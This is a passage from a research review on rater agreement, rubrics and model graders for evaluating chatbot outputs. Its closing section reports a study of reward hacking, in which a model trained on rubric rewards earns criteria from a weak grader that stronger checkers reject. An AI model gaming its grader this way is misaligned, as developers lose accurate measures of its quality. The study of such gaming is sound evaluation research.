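Several experiments that compared crowd workers' answers with reference labels show that exchanging reasons can make answers more accurate. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) used the relation-extraction task from the previous section, in which workers decide whether a sentence shows that a person lived in a place. One group only answered, while the other also wrote a justification, read an argument for the opposite answer and could then change their minds.

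Workers who only answered were right 59% of the time, compared with 71% for those who also wrote a justification and then read opposing arguments. The second group was already at 66% before reading any opposing argument, so writing a justification may account for more than half of the gain. The researchers couldn't rule out that less careful workers had dropped out of the longer task.

Two features of the experiment suggest that an ordinary meeting would help less. First, the opposing arguments came from people who had been the most accurate on other sentences, and a project without reference labels can't select arguments this way. Second, the correct answer was "yes" for all the sentences, so anything that made workers more likely to say "yes" would have looked like better judgment.

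Arguments can also mislead people. In an early prototype, bad arguments moved almost as many workers away from correct answers as good arguments moved toward them. Drapeau and colleagues also compared arguments by other workers with arguments they had written themselves. Workers changed their answers 20% of the time after reading a fellow worker's argument and 46% after reading a researcher's, but the share of changes that led to the right answer was about the same. Final accuracy was higher with the researchers' arguments (80% versus 71%), though this difference could be due to chance. A persuasive senior rater could similarly get more people to change their answers in a meeting, which would lower accuracy if she were usually wrong about the disputed items.

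The method takes longer. Workers needed a median of 25 minutes for 20 sentences, compared with 15 minutes for answering alone. A developer could spend that money on more raters instead, so Drapeau and colleagues simulated both choices with a budget of up to $1.20 per question:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| More answers, majority vote | 58% |
| More answers, weighted by estimated reliability | 64% |
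| Justifying and reconsidering, with selected workers | 84% |

More votes barely helped because the researchers chose sentences that workers often got wrong. The answer usually stopped changing after three or four workers, and later workers made the same mistake. On easier items, extra votes would help more and workers would have little to argue about.

The 84% also depended on selecting workers who wrote more complex justifications. Without this filter, the method did no better than simple voting at 30 cents per question. The budget left out the cost of recruiting and testing the workers the filter rejected. A later team tried the same filter and found that it didn't improve quality.

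### Live discussion

In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) had workers with opposing answers discuss them in a live chat. Workers first had to pass a tutorial and a test, and they practiced recognizing good arguments. The researchers also gave each rule in the guideline a short name so that workers could cite it easily.

Chen and colleagues compared discussion with a version of Drapeau's method, using mostly the same difficult sentences. They also tested discussion on a word puzzle with about 7 to 10 possible answers, where anyone writing a justification in advance would have to argue against every alternative.

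| Task and method | Gain in accuracy | Average time per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Relation extraction, one opposing argument | 6.8 points | 14 seconds |
| Relation extraction, live discussion | 16.7 points | 225 seconds |
| Word puzzle, live discussion | 32.1 points | 124 seconds |

On the word puzzle, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. Only 12 workers took part, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance. The puzzles were well suited to discussion because the best answer was hard to find but fairly easy to recognize once someone had explained it. Raters can similarly recognize that a chatbot has invented a citation once someone points it out, but they may still disagree about whether an answer is slightly too formal after discussing it.

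Discussion produced the larger gain on relation extraction but took much more time. Workers in the discussion group covered only seven or eight sentences each, while the others covered 23. That works out to about 1.3 more correct answers per worker from discussion, and about 1.6 from reading an opposing argument, which took far less time. But after combining several workers' answers and allowing for cost, Chen and colleagues still found discussion about 5 points more accurate. It may be worth the time for the few items that a project must get right.

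Some of the benefit of discussion could come from looking at an item again. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested this by having some workers reconsider their answers alone and others reconsider after seeing how the group had split. Neither set of workers improved significantly, but workers who discussed the items in groups of two or three did, on 25 relation-extraction sentences with known answers. The procedure had four stages of about 15 minutes each.

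Workers could also call a disagreement "irresolvable", and the researchers excluded those answers when they calculated accuracy. This option is sensible because it gives people an alternative to false consensus, but part of the gain could come from doubtful workers withdrawing wrong answers rather than correcting them.

Schaekermann and colleagues concluded that their design discouraged people from following the majority. When two workers disagreed with a third, the group adopted the majority's answer about half the time. But the remaining cases include groups that never reached agreement, so the majority may still have won more often than the minority. Workers also expected a bonus if everyone in the group chose the expert answer, which gave them a reason to reach a shared answer.

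In the same study, groups were more likely to settle on a wrong answer when members thought the item needed more expertise, so the organizer should find an expert for such items instead of asking the group to talk longer. Surprisingly, groups in which everyone wrote about the same amount were less likely to reach the correct answer. Perhaps in the more successful groups, one person had noticed the relevant rule and did most of the explaining. One person dominating the discussion isn't always a bad sign, but the study doesn't show how to tell whether that person is informed or merely confident.

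In another task, workers discussed whether product reviews were sarcastic, without a formal definition of sarcasm. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that workers were at least as likely to reach consensus on this task as on relation extraction. A group can therefore agree easily on a question that has no clear answer. Under a descriptive guideline, that consensus would erase the disagreement the developer wanted to record.

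All the accuracy gains above are for items that workers had just discussed. A developer with 100,000 responses to label needs raters to improve on the ones they will never discuss. Chen's experiments provide only weak evidence that learning carries over to new items. Workers explicitly drew on an earlier discussion in 10% to 16% of the discussions that reached the correct answer, but they sometimes discussed one question with several partners, so the earlier discussion may have been about the same question.

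The job-performance experiments give a better reason to expect calibration sessions to raise accuracy, since practice with feedback made those raters more accurate on films they hadn't seen before. A session should have a similar effect if the person making the rulings knows the right answers. There is much less reason to expect this from a meeting in which raters of equal knowledge only compare opinions. For example, OpenAI's researchers reached 95% agreement after discussion, but that doesn't show their judgments were accurate.

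### Drift between sessions

The effect of even a successful calibration session may wear off. Pradhan and colleagues cite two studies, from 2013 and 2017, which found that raters interpret and apply a guideline differently as their work goes on. Some of this change is learning, which a project can speed up by training raters on important borderline cases before the work starts. The change is a problem when the raters' standard moves away from what the developer wants, or keeps changing.

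Drift varied across the projects described earlier. OpenAI reported drift in 2019 but little in 2020, and most of the experts who relabeled web pages seem to have changed their standards within four weeks. These projects differed in too many ways to show whether close supervision prevents drift.

Drift distorts comparisons most when the material also changes over time. If raters judge an old model's answers in March and a new model's in June, and become stricter in between, the new model will look worse than it is. The Norwegian study avoided this problem by giving each rater all 300 pairs in random order. Any drift over those 15 to 20 hours would have made the labels noisier without systematically favoring one of the models.

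When a project can't randomize the order of items, it can check for drift by including some of the same previously rated items in every batch. Agreement between raters is a poor way to detect drift because they can all drift together, for instance when everyone gets used to a chatbot's long disclaimers and stops marking them down. Comparing new ratings of the repeated items with the original ones would reveal this, provided that raters don't remember their earlier answers.

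None of these studies compared different schedules for repeating sessions, so they don't support a fixed interval such as once a month. Another session makes more sense when raters' answers on the repeated items shift, when the guideline changes, or when a new model produces responses unlike those raters have seen before. Small checks can raise false alarms. If a rater is normally right on 85% of items, her score on 50 items has a standard error of 5 points, so a fall to 80% may be chance. The average score of ten such raters has a standard error of only about 1.6 points if their errors are independent, so a 5-point fall in that average probably means the group has drifted.

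## Do structured rubrics improve human judgments?

A rubric separates finding the faults in a response from weighing them. Raters judge the response on one criterion at a time, and a formula combines their answers. Researchers call this analytic rating. In holistic rating, the rater weighs the faults herself and gives one overall judgment.

### Building a rubric

Writing a rubric starts with choosing criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides rubrics for 1,147 pairs of chatbot responses. Some criteria come directly from the user's request, such as "list three reasons". Others have to be inferred. For example, an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon, even if the request doesn't mention it. Two people wrote criteria for each request without seeing the responses, so that they couldn't tailor the rubric to an answer they liked. A senior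 reviewer then merged their two versions, keeping only the criteria they agreed on.

Next, the rubric writer splits the criteria into checks that each cover one requirement. If a criterion combines two, such as "accurate and concise," a rater can't correctly mark a response that is accurate but long. Zhang and colleagues' rubrics contain 2 to 10 of these checks, each answered yes or no.

Some qualities come in degrees, so a rubric's author may describe several levels instead of using a yes-or-no check. On a question about a child's fever medicine, a response could get two points for giving the correct dose and the daily maximum, one point for giving only the correct dose, and zero if the dose is wrong or missing. Levels keep more detail than yes-or-no checks, but each boundary between levels is another place where raters can disagree.

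Finally, the author decides how much each check counts and how to add up the results. Some rubrics also deduct points for faults such as invented facts.

### When the total picks the worse response

Suppose the rubric for the fever medicine question has ten yes-or-no checks. One covers the dose, and the other nine cover matters such as the time between doses, when to call a doctor, plain language and length.

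| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Correct | Ten times too high |
| Other checks passed, out of nine | 7 | 9 |
| Total if every check is worth 1 point | 8 | 9 |
| Total if the dose is worth 5 points | 12 | 9 |

Anyone making an overall judgment would choose A, because B could poison the child. With equal weights, the rubric chooses B.

Making the dose worth five points fixes the result for this pair, but it wouldn't for every pair. A response with the correct dose that passes only three of the other checks would score 8 and still lose to B. To guarantee that a response with the wrong dose never beats one with the correct dose, the rubric's author would have to make the dose worth more than the other nine checks combined.

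A simpler solution is a rule that a fatal error limits the total, whatever else the response does well. Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues (2025), in *DETECT*, used such a rule to evaluate simplified German sentences. Raters scored each sentence from 0 to 100 for preserving the meaning (M), simplicity (S) and fluency (F). If all three scores were at least 25, the total was:

0.4M + 0.4S + 0.2F

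If any of the three scores was below 25, the lowest score became the total. For example, a simple, fluent sentence that says something quite different from the original might score M = 10, S = 95 and F = 100. Its weighted average would be 62, but its total under this rule would be 10.

The rule makes the total score very sensitive to small changes in M near the cutoff. If simplicity and fluency are both 100, raising M from 24 to 25 raises the total from 24 to 70. Raters would need clear examples of what a 25 looks like.

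### Good rubrics against bad ones

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the quality of a rubric affects human raters' judgments. Two people experienced in evaluating language models judged which response was better in 100 of the pairs, using rubrics written either by people or by Google's Gemini. Gemini also judged the pairs with both kinds of rubric.

| Who judged | Accuracy with human-written rubrics | Accuracy with Gemini-written rubrics |
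|---|---|---|
| Two people | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

A difference of 31 percentage points on 100 pairs is far too large to be due to chance. One example in the paper suggests how a bad rubric can mislead a careful rater. A user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, but didn't give an interest rate. Under the human-written rubric, the better response was one that asked for the rate. The criteria in the model-written rubric covered the arithmetic, so a response that assumed a rate of 3% came out ahead. Every rater who applied that rubric correctly would make the same error.

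The study had no group that judged the pairs without a rubric, so its results don't show whether the human-written rubrics helped or the model-written ones hurt. If raters without a rubric would have been right 92% of the time, the human-written rubrics added nothing and the model-written ones greatly reduced accuracy. If they would have been right 61% of the time, the human-written rubrics greatly improved accuracy and the model-written ones had no effect. The results are also consistent with any figure in between.

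The researchers took the pairs from existing datasets and used the human preferences in those datasets as reference labels. This avoids the main problem with the wheelchair-access experiment, where the people who wrote the rubrics also decided the correct answers. But the earlier raters had stated their preferences without using these rubrics, so the study can't show that a rubric corrects mistakes in ordinary human judgment. If a rubric helped a rater notice that an original label was wrong, her measured accuracy would fall.

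The researchers did test automated judges without a rubric. On the full set of pairs, the seven models were 39–57% accurate without a rubric, 47–60% with rubrics they had written themselves, and 73–85% with human-written rubrics. Every model improved at each step.

These gains would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs because the researchers selected difficult ones, including many in which the worse response was much longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. These features may be why some models did worse than random guessing without a rubric. People may be less easily misled by them, so the results for models can't replace the missing human group.

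### Lawyers with and without a rubric

Few studies directly compare people working with and without a rubric, and in the main recent one, rubrics did worse. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practicing lawyers to evaluate AI-written legal work on 30 tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview or revising a contract clause. For each task, the researchers prompted Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work of excellent, good and intermediate quality.

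The lawyers alternated between two methods from task to task. With the first, they scored the three documents one at a time, using a detailed rubric that legal experts had written for that task. With the second, they chose the better document in each pair without a rubric.

| | Scoring with a rubric | Choosing between two without one |
|---|---|---|
| How often the lawyer favored the higher-quality document | 54.2% | 66.9% |
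| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations differ much more than the percentages because the researchers calculated the correlations after combining the lawyers' judgments. Each pair of quality levels had about 17 judgments per task. If 17 independent judgments are each right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each is right only 54.2% of the time.

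Many of the rubrics' criteria failed to distinguish between the documents. When Yang and colleagues compared two documents criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the results were ties. The prompts had made the documents differ in qualities such as analytical depth, nuance and willingness to take a position. A criterion that checks whether a memo mentions a particular clause would miss these differences if all three versions mention it. Better rubrics, or rubrics designed for these qualities, might have done better.

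Length seriously complicates this result because the higher-quality documents also tended to be longer. The researchers therefore had lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which the lower-quality document had been regenerated to reverse which one was longer. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share would reduce the 66.9% to about 56%, close to the 54.2% for rubrics. This adjustment may lower the figure for comparisons too much, since thorough legal work often needs more words, and the researchers did not make the same adjustment for rubrics.

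The reference labels are also uncertain because they come from the instructions given to Claude. A document Claude wrote under the "excellent" prompt could be worse than one it wrote under the "good" prompt. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 compared 100 such pairs, it preferred the "excellent" document in 69. An experienced lawyer had reviewed the approach and considered the differences realistic, but some of the judgments counted as lawyers' errors may have been correct.

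The experiment also changed two things at once, because lawyers without a rubric compared documents while lawyers with one scored them individually. Comparing may itself be easier than scoring. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, found that individual experts' rankings were closer to the group consensus when they compared two items (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they scored items one at a time (0.71 to 0.87). To isolate the rubric's effect, Yang and colleagues would have needed some lawyers to compare documents with a rubric or score them without one.

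### Counting facts in a summary

Rubrics look much better on narrower tasks. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) wanted to measure whether a summary contains the important information from a text. They split human-written reference summaries into small facts, and Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test checked whether each fact appeared in a model's summary. A summary's basic score was the share of these facts it contained.

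On a subset of news articles, workers from the same pool also gave summaries holistic ratings from 1 to 5. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

| What workers judged | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Whether each fact from the reference summary was present | 0.75 |
| How similar the summary was to the reference summary, from 1 to 5 | 0.27 |
| How well the summary covered the article, from 1 to 5 | 0.22 |
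| How good the summary seemed without the article, from 1 to 5 | 0.35 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because both tasks measured overlap with the same reference summary. They are good evidence that people agree more when they judge this overlap one small fact at a time. The figure for individual facts comes from a larger set of texts, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

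The holistic ratings had low agreement, but a more worrying problem is that they may mostly reflect which summaries the workers liked, rather than how well the summaries covered the article. Across 12 summarization systems, the ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with ratings from people who hadn't seen the article, and of 0.88 with the length of the summaries.

Checking summaries for individual facts could reverse the ranking that holistic ratings gave. In a comparison of four models, GPT-3 had the highest average rating for covering the article, 3.76 out of 5, but its summaries contained the smallest share of the facts in the reference summaries, 27%. The holistic ratings may still have been right, because the fact check gave no credit for an important fact that the reference summary lacked. Workers rated the reference summaries only 2.94 for coverage, lower than they rated any of the four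 models, and Stiennon and colleagues had also found that reference summaries of news articles often omitted key points.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness and that they counted every fact equally. They also argue that any subjectivity in how they wrote the facts shouldn't favor one system, because they used the same facts for every system. But a system whose summaries emphasize the same things as the reference will still benefit. The method removes most of the disagreement between raters by leaving the hardest decision, which facts matter, to whoever wrote the reference.

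### Marking errors in translations

Translation researchers have for years compared single quality scores with more structured methods. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained experts mark each error in a translation, assign it a category such as grammar or mistranslation, and label it major or minor. A common formula subtracts five points for each major error and one for each minor error.

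In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a lighter version of MQM. Raters mark major and minor errors without choosing categories, then give the passage an overall score from 0 to 100. The researchers tested it on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and a human translator. They used an earlier MQM evaluation by a different group of experts as the reference for comparison.

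Error Span Annotation and a new round of MQM each ordered 74 of 78 pairs of systems (94.9%) the same way as the reference. Single quality scores from an earlier evaluation did worse. The choice of reference may have favored MQM, which would make the strong performance of Error Span Annotation, the lighter method, more impressive.

The advantage over single scores nearly disappeared for individual passages:

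| | Single score | MQM | Error Span Annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the reference on individual passages | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.23 and 0.25 (two groups) |
| Damaged passage scored below the original | Not tested | 78% | 86% |
| Rater marked the damage itself | Not tested | 76% | 56% |
| Typical time per passage | Not measured | 49 seconds | 34 seconds |

The researchers created the damaged passages by replacing part of a translation with random words. These results are the study's best measure of accuracy because the damaged version was known to be worse. Raters using the lighter method more often scored the damaged version lower than the original, but MQM raters were better at locating the damage. A developer who wants to know which translation is better could reasonably choose the lighter method, while one who needs to fix the translations may prefer MQM.

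The overall score in Error Span Annotation was also useful. When Kocmi and colleagues calculated a score from the marked errors alone, the correlations with the reference fell to 0.17 and 0.24. Looking for errors may help raters most when they can then decide for themselves how much the errors matter.

Even with detailed categories, raters didn't apply the same threshold for what counts as an error. The experts in the earlier MQM evaluation marked 3.37 errors per passage, while those in the new round marked 0.53. When the new experts repeated their work two months later, they marked an overlapping error in only about 30% of cases. The two groups using the lighter method agreed with each other more than the two MQM groups did, but the MQM groups had also used different software. The study didn't measure agreement for single scores, so it can't show that structured methods improve agreement.

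Many of the inconsistencies probably come from errors that raters overlook. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, asked professional translators to review MQM evaluations. When translators reviewed their own evaluations, they removed about 10% of the errors they had marked, but marked new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese-English translations and 41% for English-German. After a second pass, translators agreed more about where the errors were and which of two translations was better.

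The researchers take this as evidence of higher quality, which is reasonable, though raters who mark more text will also overlap more by chance. Reviewers may also accept mistakes in someone else's list. When the researchers planted false errors, reviewers left 13% of them unchanged in Chinese-English translations and 25% in English-German, and one reviewer left 79%.

### A large gain that may not come from the rubric

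The German simplification study seems to show a large improvement in agreement. Three experts scored 360 simplified sentences, and their alpha for the total score was 0.75. An earlier English study, in which raters used one combined scale for simplicity, meaning and fluency, reported an alpha of 0.32.

The two studies had different raters, texts and languages, so the difference can't show what the separate criteria contributed. Korobeynikova and colleagues also had the experts check that their scores were consistent with a separate ranking.

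Another possible explanation is that the experts agreed well on the total mainly because they agreed about the sentences that had gone badly wrong. Some simplifications lost the meaning completely, and the rule about low scores then made the total equal to the lowest score. Alpha was 0.78 for preserving the meaning but only 0.37 for simplicity and 0.38 for fluency, so separating the criteria did not make the experts agree about what counts as simple.

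### Objections to checklists

A common objection to checklists is that they miss whatever their authors didn't think of. A legal memo could meet every criterion and still give the client bad advice. The author can add criteria after reading some responses, but the rubric may then favor those responses. A better safeguard is to have raters give an overall rating as well. If they keep giving low overall ratings to responses that pass every check, the rubric is probably missing something. Error Span Annotation works partly in this way, since a rater can lower the final score for a problem she didn't mark.

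High agreement can also come from trivial items. Suppose raters agree 98% of the time on seven easy checks in a ten-check rubric, but only 60% of the time on the other three. Average agreement is 87%, even though raters are close to guessing on the checks that matter. Reporting agreement for each check, corrected for chance, would show this. The problem is less of a concern for the gain in Liu and colleagues' summary study because alpha corrects for chance.

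However, deleting every check that nearly all responses pass would be a mistake. Even if nearly all responses give a safe dose, raters still need the check to catch the one that doesn't. It makes more sense to delete checks that wouldn't matter even if a response failed them. Some checks may contribute nothing to the result, as *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found for certain items that automated graders used.

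Splitting a judgment into ten checks doesn't necessarily make the ten answers independent either. Yang and colleagues cite research in which raters' general impressions of student writing influenced their scores on individual criteria, which is the halo effect described earlier. Narrow factual checks should leave less room for that influence than a score for "clarity".

The objection about weights is harder to answer because any choice of weights favors some users' needs over others'. Under the usual MQM formula, a translation with one major error loses five points and ranks above a translation with six minor errors. If the penalty for a major error were ten points, the order would be reversed. Someone translating a contract might well prefer six clumsy phrases to one reversed obligation, but someone translating a novel might not share that preference.

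Holistic raters make the same trade-offs without writing them down, so removing the rubric doesn't remove the value judgment. Written weights at least let other people see that judgment and object to it. A developer can also recalculate the results with several reasonable sets of weights. If model A beats model B under all of them, the exact weights don't matter much. If the winner changes, the developer has to decide which faults her users would mind most, and collecting more checklists won't settle that.

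## What changes when people write the rubric and a model applies it?

In most of the experiments so far, people judged the responses themselves. In 2025 and 2026, many researchers and developers instead had experts write a set of criteria for each prompt and used a language model as an automated grader to check every response against them. The scores can rank models on a benchmark or serve as the reward when a developer trains a model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists one benchmark with 31,607 criteria for 1,899 tasks.

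In a typical scheme, each criterion has a number of points, which is negative for faults:

score = points for all the criteria that apply to the response / total positive points available

Suppose the rubric for the fever medicine question gives 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for the daily maximum, 2 for saying when to call a doctor, and −4 for inventing a side effect. A response that gives the dose and the maximum but invents a side effect scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.4.

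### Mistakes in the criteria

If an expert writes one bad criterion, it affects the score of every response to that prompt, so even a careless slip becomes a systematic error. A rater who misreads one response produces only one bad label, which other raters may outvote.

Disagreement between people can also become harder to see. In the earlier example, 70% of raters thought a chatbot shouldn't state a child's dose, and the individual labels left some evidence that the other 30% disagreed. If one expert who shares the majority's view writes the criterion "Refers the parent to a pharmacist instead of stating a dose", the grader will reward every refusal, and the scores won't show that other experts would have objected. But the mistake is easier to fix, because the developer can correct one criterion and have the model grade everything again, whereas bad human labels would need new human judgments.

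*FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports errors in the expert-written rubrics for 3 of 45 finance questions. On a question about the restaurant chain Shake Shack, the rubric included changes in pre-opening and administrative expenses when calculating restaurant-level profit, which excludes both. A response with the right figure would have lost points. Two of the three analysts who reviewed it identified the error, but the third didn't mention it and preferred the expert's rubric to a machine-written alternative.

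The weights in a rubric can also be wrong. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine ways a rubric can fail, including subjective wording, missing criteria, several requirements in one criterion, and badly chosen weights. It reports that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. But the "expert panel" that decided what was essential was a language model playing five personas, so this result measures disagreement between experts and a model. Most of the rubrics did not have their weights backwards, whereas about half would have if the weights had been unrelated to the panel's votes.

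Benchmark teams review rubrics to try to catch errors. For *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, an independent expert marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree". For *Xpertbench* (2026), experts revised criteria drafted by a model, at least one other expert in the field reviewed them, and senior experts checked about 30% of the tasks. These steps should help, but the Shake Shack rubric suggests that one reviewer may not be enough.

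### HealthBench: physicians write, GPT-4.1 grades

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is one of the largest examples of a model applying criteria written by people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 medical conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets it.

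OpenAI tested the grader by comparing its verdicts with those of physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes the 60,896 verdicts that 186 physicians gave on whether responses met particular criteria. The test used only 34 "consensus" criteria, each of which applied to many conversations. OpenAI attached one to a conversation only if most of the physicians consulted agreed that it was appropriate. The test therefore provides little direct evidence about the thousands of other criteria, each of which physicians wrote for a single conversation. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes deriving criteria from medical guidelines instead, objects that HealthBench gives no clear rationale for ranking one criterion above another.

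The grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Its macro F1 was 0.709. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts equally. Borgohain and Mariathas give a range of 55% to 75% for both kinds of agreement. These are probably F1 scores too, because the physicians gave the same verdict in 77.5% of cases, which is above that range.

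The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance. Their 77.5% agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.36.

A grader that matches physicians this well could still be less useful than a group of physicians. Suppose the grader and each physician are right on 85% of cases and make independent errors. Any two would agree about 75% of the time. A majority vote of three physicians would be right 94% of the time, but running the same grader three times would add little if it repeats its mistakes.

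Unlike most of the research in this section, Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis is directly about people applying a rubric. Some physicians were stricter than others, but this accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing information mattered more:

| Type of conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
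| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

This suggests that adding a patient's age or symptoms to a conversation may sometimes improve agreement more than rewriting the criterion. But the effect could be modest, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The researchers also didn't edit any conversations to see whether agreement improved.

### Which edits bring graders closer to people?

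*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, by Huynh and colleagues, tested edits to rubrics used by two model graders, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers took existing human ratings of student essays and of model responses to instructions, and measured the graders' agreement with them using Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order the same items (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship).

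The edited rubrics included context where it was available and examples of high-, medium- and low-scoring work, and the grader judged each criterion in a separate request. These changes usually helped GPT-4o on essays. For word choice on one essay topic, its agreement with people (tau) rose from 0.44 to 0.55. Llama benefited less consistently. On three of the five criteria for that topic, it agreed with people significantly less with the examples and context than with separate requests alone.

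The results for model responses are more relevant here:

| How the grader judged responses to instructions | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one request | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Each criterion in a separate request | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Separate requests, with examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| One overall score, with examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |

Separating the criteria made a large difference, because the graders answered "yes" too readily when they saw all the questions together. Examples made little difference to the separate checks. They seemed to help with overall scores, but those gains weren't statistically significant. The evidence that examples help is therefore stronger for GPT-4o's essay grading than for judging AI outputs.

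Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex rubrics tend to reduce agreement. GPT-4o's tau was 0.44 for the essay topic with the most complex overall rubric, and 0.70 and 0.63 for the two topics with simpler rubrics. But the essays and topics also differed, so complexity may not be the cause.

Only the model graders received the edited rubrics. The human ratings came from people who had used the originals, so the study doesn't show whether the same edits would make people more accurate. One edit, having the model judge each criterion without seeing its previous answers, can't be reproduced exactly with people. They retain some memory of their earlier answers, so the halo effect could still influence them.

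Two more studies found small gains from examples. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Google's Gemini grade students' chemistry answers against yes-or-no criteria. Giving it five graded examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 decisions but making 32 others wrong.

In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied rubrics for long research reports written by AI systems. For each rubric, one person drafted the prompt and criteria, a second reviewed them and worked with the first on revisions, and a third made the final changes. The writers had strong science or engineering backgrounds and chose subjects they knew, but weren't necessarily specialists. They wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 prompts.

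The researchers then changed the wording of the criteria and compared a grader's verdicts with those of nine human experts. The figures are macro F1 scores for three AI systems' reports, using "satisfied" and "not satisfied" as the possible verdicts:

| Reports by | Human-written, no examples | Human-written, with short examples | Expanded by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
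| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

Short examples raised agreement by 1 to 3 points, while having a model expand the criteria lowered it by 19 to 22. People had written the original criteria, so this is a different problem from the gap between human-written and model-written rubrics described earlier. The model had added qualifiers and examples, which may have changed what the criteria required. If "explains the main risks" becomes "explains the main financial, legal and environmental risks, with evidence", a grader can apply the new version correctly and still disagree with an expert who used the old one. The expanded criteria might also lower human raters' agreement, but the experiment didn't test this.

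### More consensus, but no closer to people

If several model graders disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. A developer could have a model rewrite the criterion until the graders agree, without paying for new human labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested one round of this rewriting with five graders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The researchers broke each rubric into smaller criteria and identified those the graders disagreed on most. A language model then rewrote these contested criteria using the disputed items and the graders' reasons. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of the other criteria in the same way. The researchers chose their hypotheses and main tests in advance and used human ratings only to evaluate the results.

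| | Original rubric | Contested criteria rewritten | Other criteria rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries: graders with each other | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| News summaries: graders with people | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench: graders with each other | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| HealthBench: graders with people | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| Chatbot dialogue: graders with each other | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
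| Chatbot dialogue: graders with people | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

The rows use different statistics, so only figures within a row are comparable. On news summaries, rewriting the contested criteria raised agreement among graders by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092), while rewriting other criteria didn't raise it. Agreement with the human experts showed no clear change (−0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021). None of the changes on the other two datasets met the researchers' standard for an effect. On HealthBench, this may be because the rewritten criteria covered only 15% of the items.

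The result for news summaries makes sense because disagreement among graders can show that a criterion is ambiguous without showing which meaning the human experts intended. For example, some graders might take "covers the important points" to mean the points that take up most of the article, while others take it to mean the points a reader most needs. Rewriting the criterion can then lead all five graders to use the wrong meaning. Human raters face the same risk in calibration sessions without a reference answer, though this experiment doesn't show how people would respond to the new wording.

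Han and Kim suggest using graders' disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean. This seems sensible and would take much less work than relabeling everything.

They also found a HealthBench criterion that a response meets only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. Two graders marked a response that consisted entirely of follow-up questions as meeting it, although one of them had correctly explained that the response should fail. Rewriting the criterion as "Asks the user for more information", with negative points, might avoid this confusion.

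### When a model trains on the rubric

Grading errors matter more when the scores are used as a training reward, because training reinforces whatever earns points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model trained this way learns to answer better or only to get higher scores from the grader.

They trained a small open model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong grader supplying the reward. Three more capable models then checked the same responses against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met, and calculated the share that all three checkers rejected:

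| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

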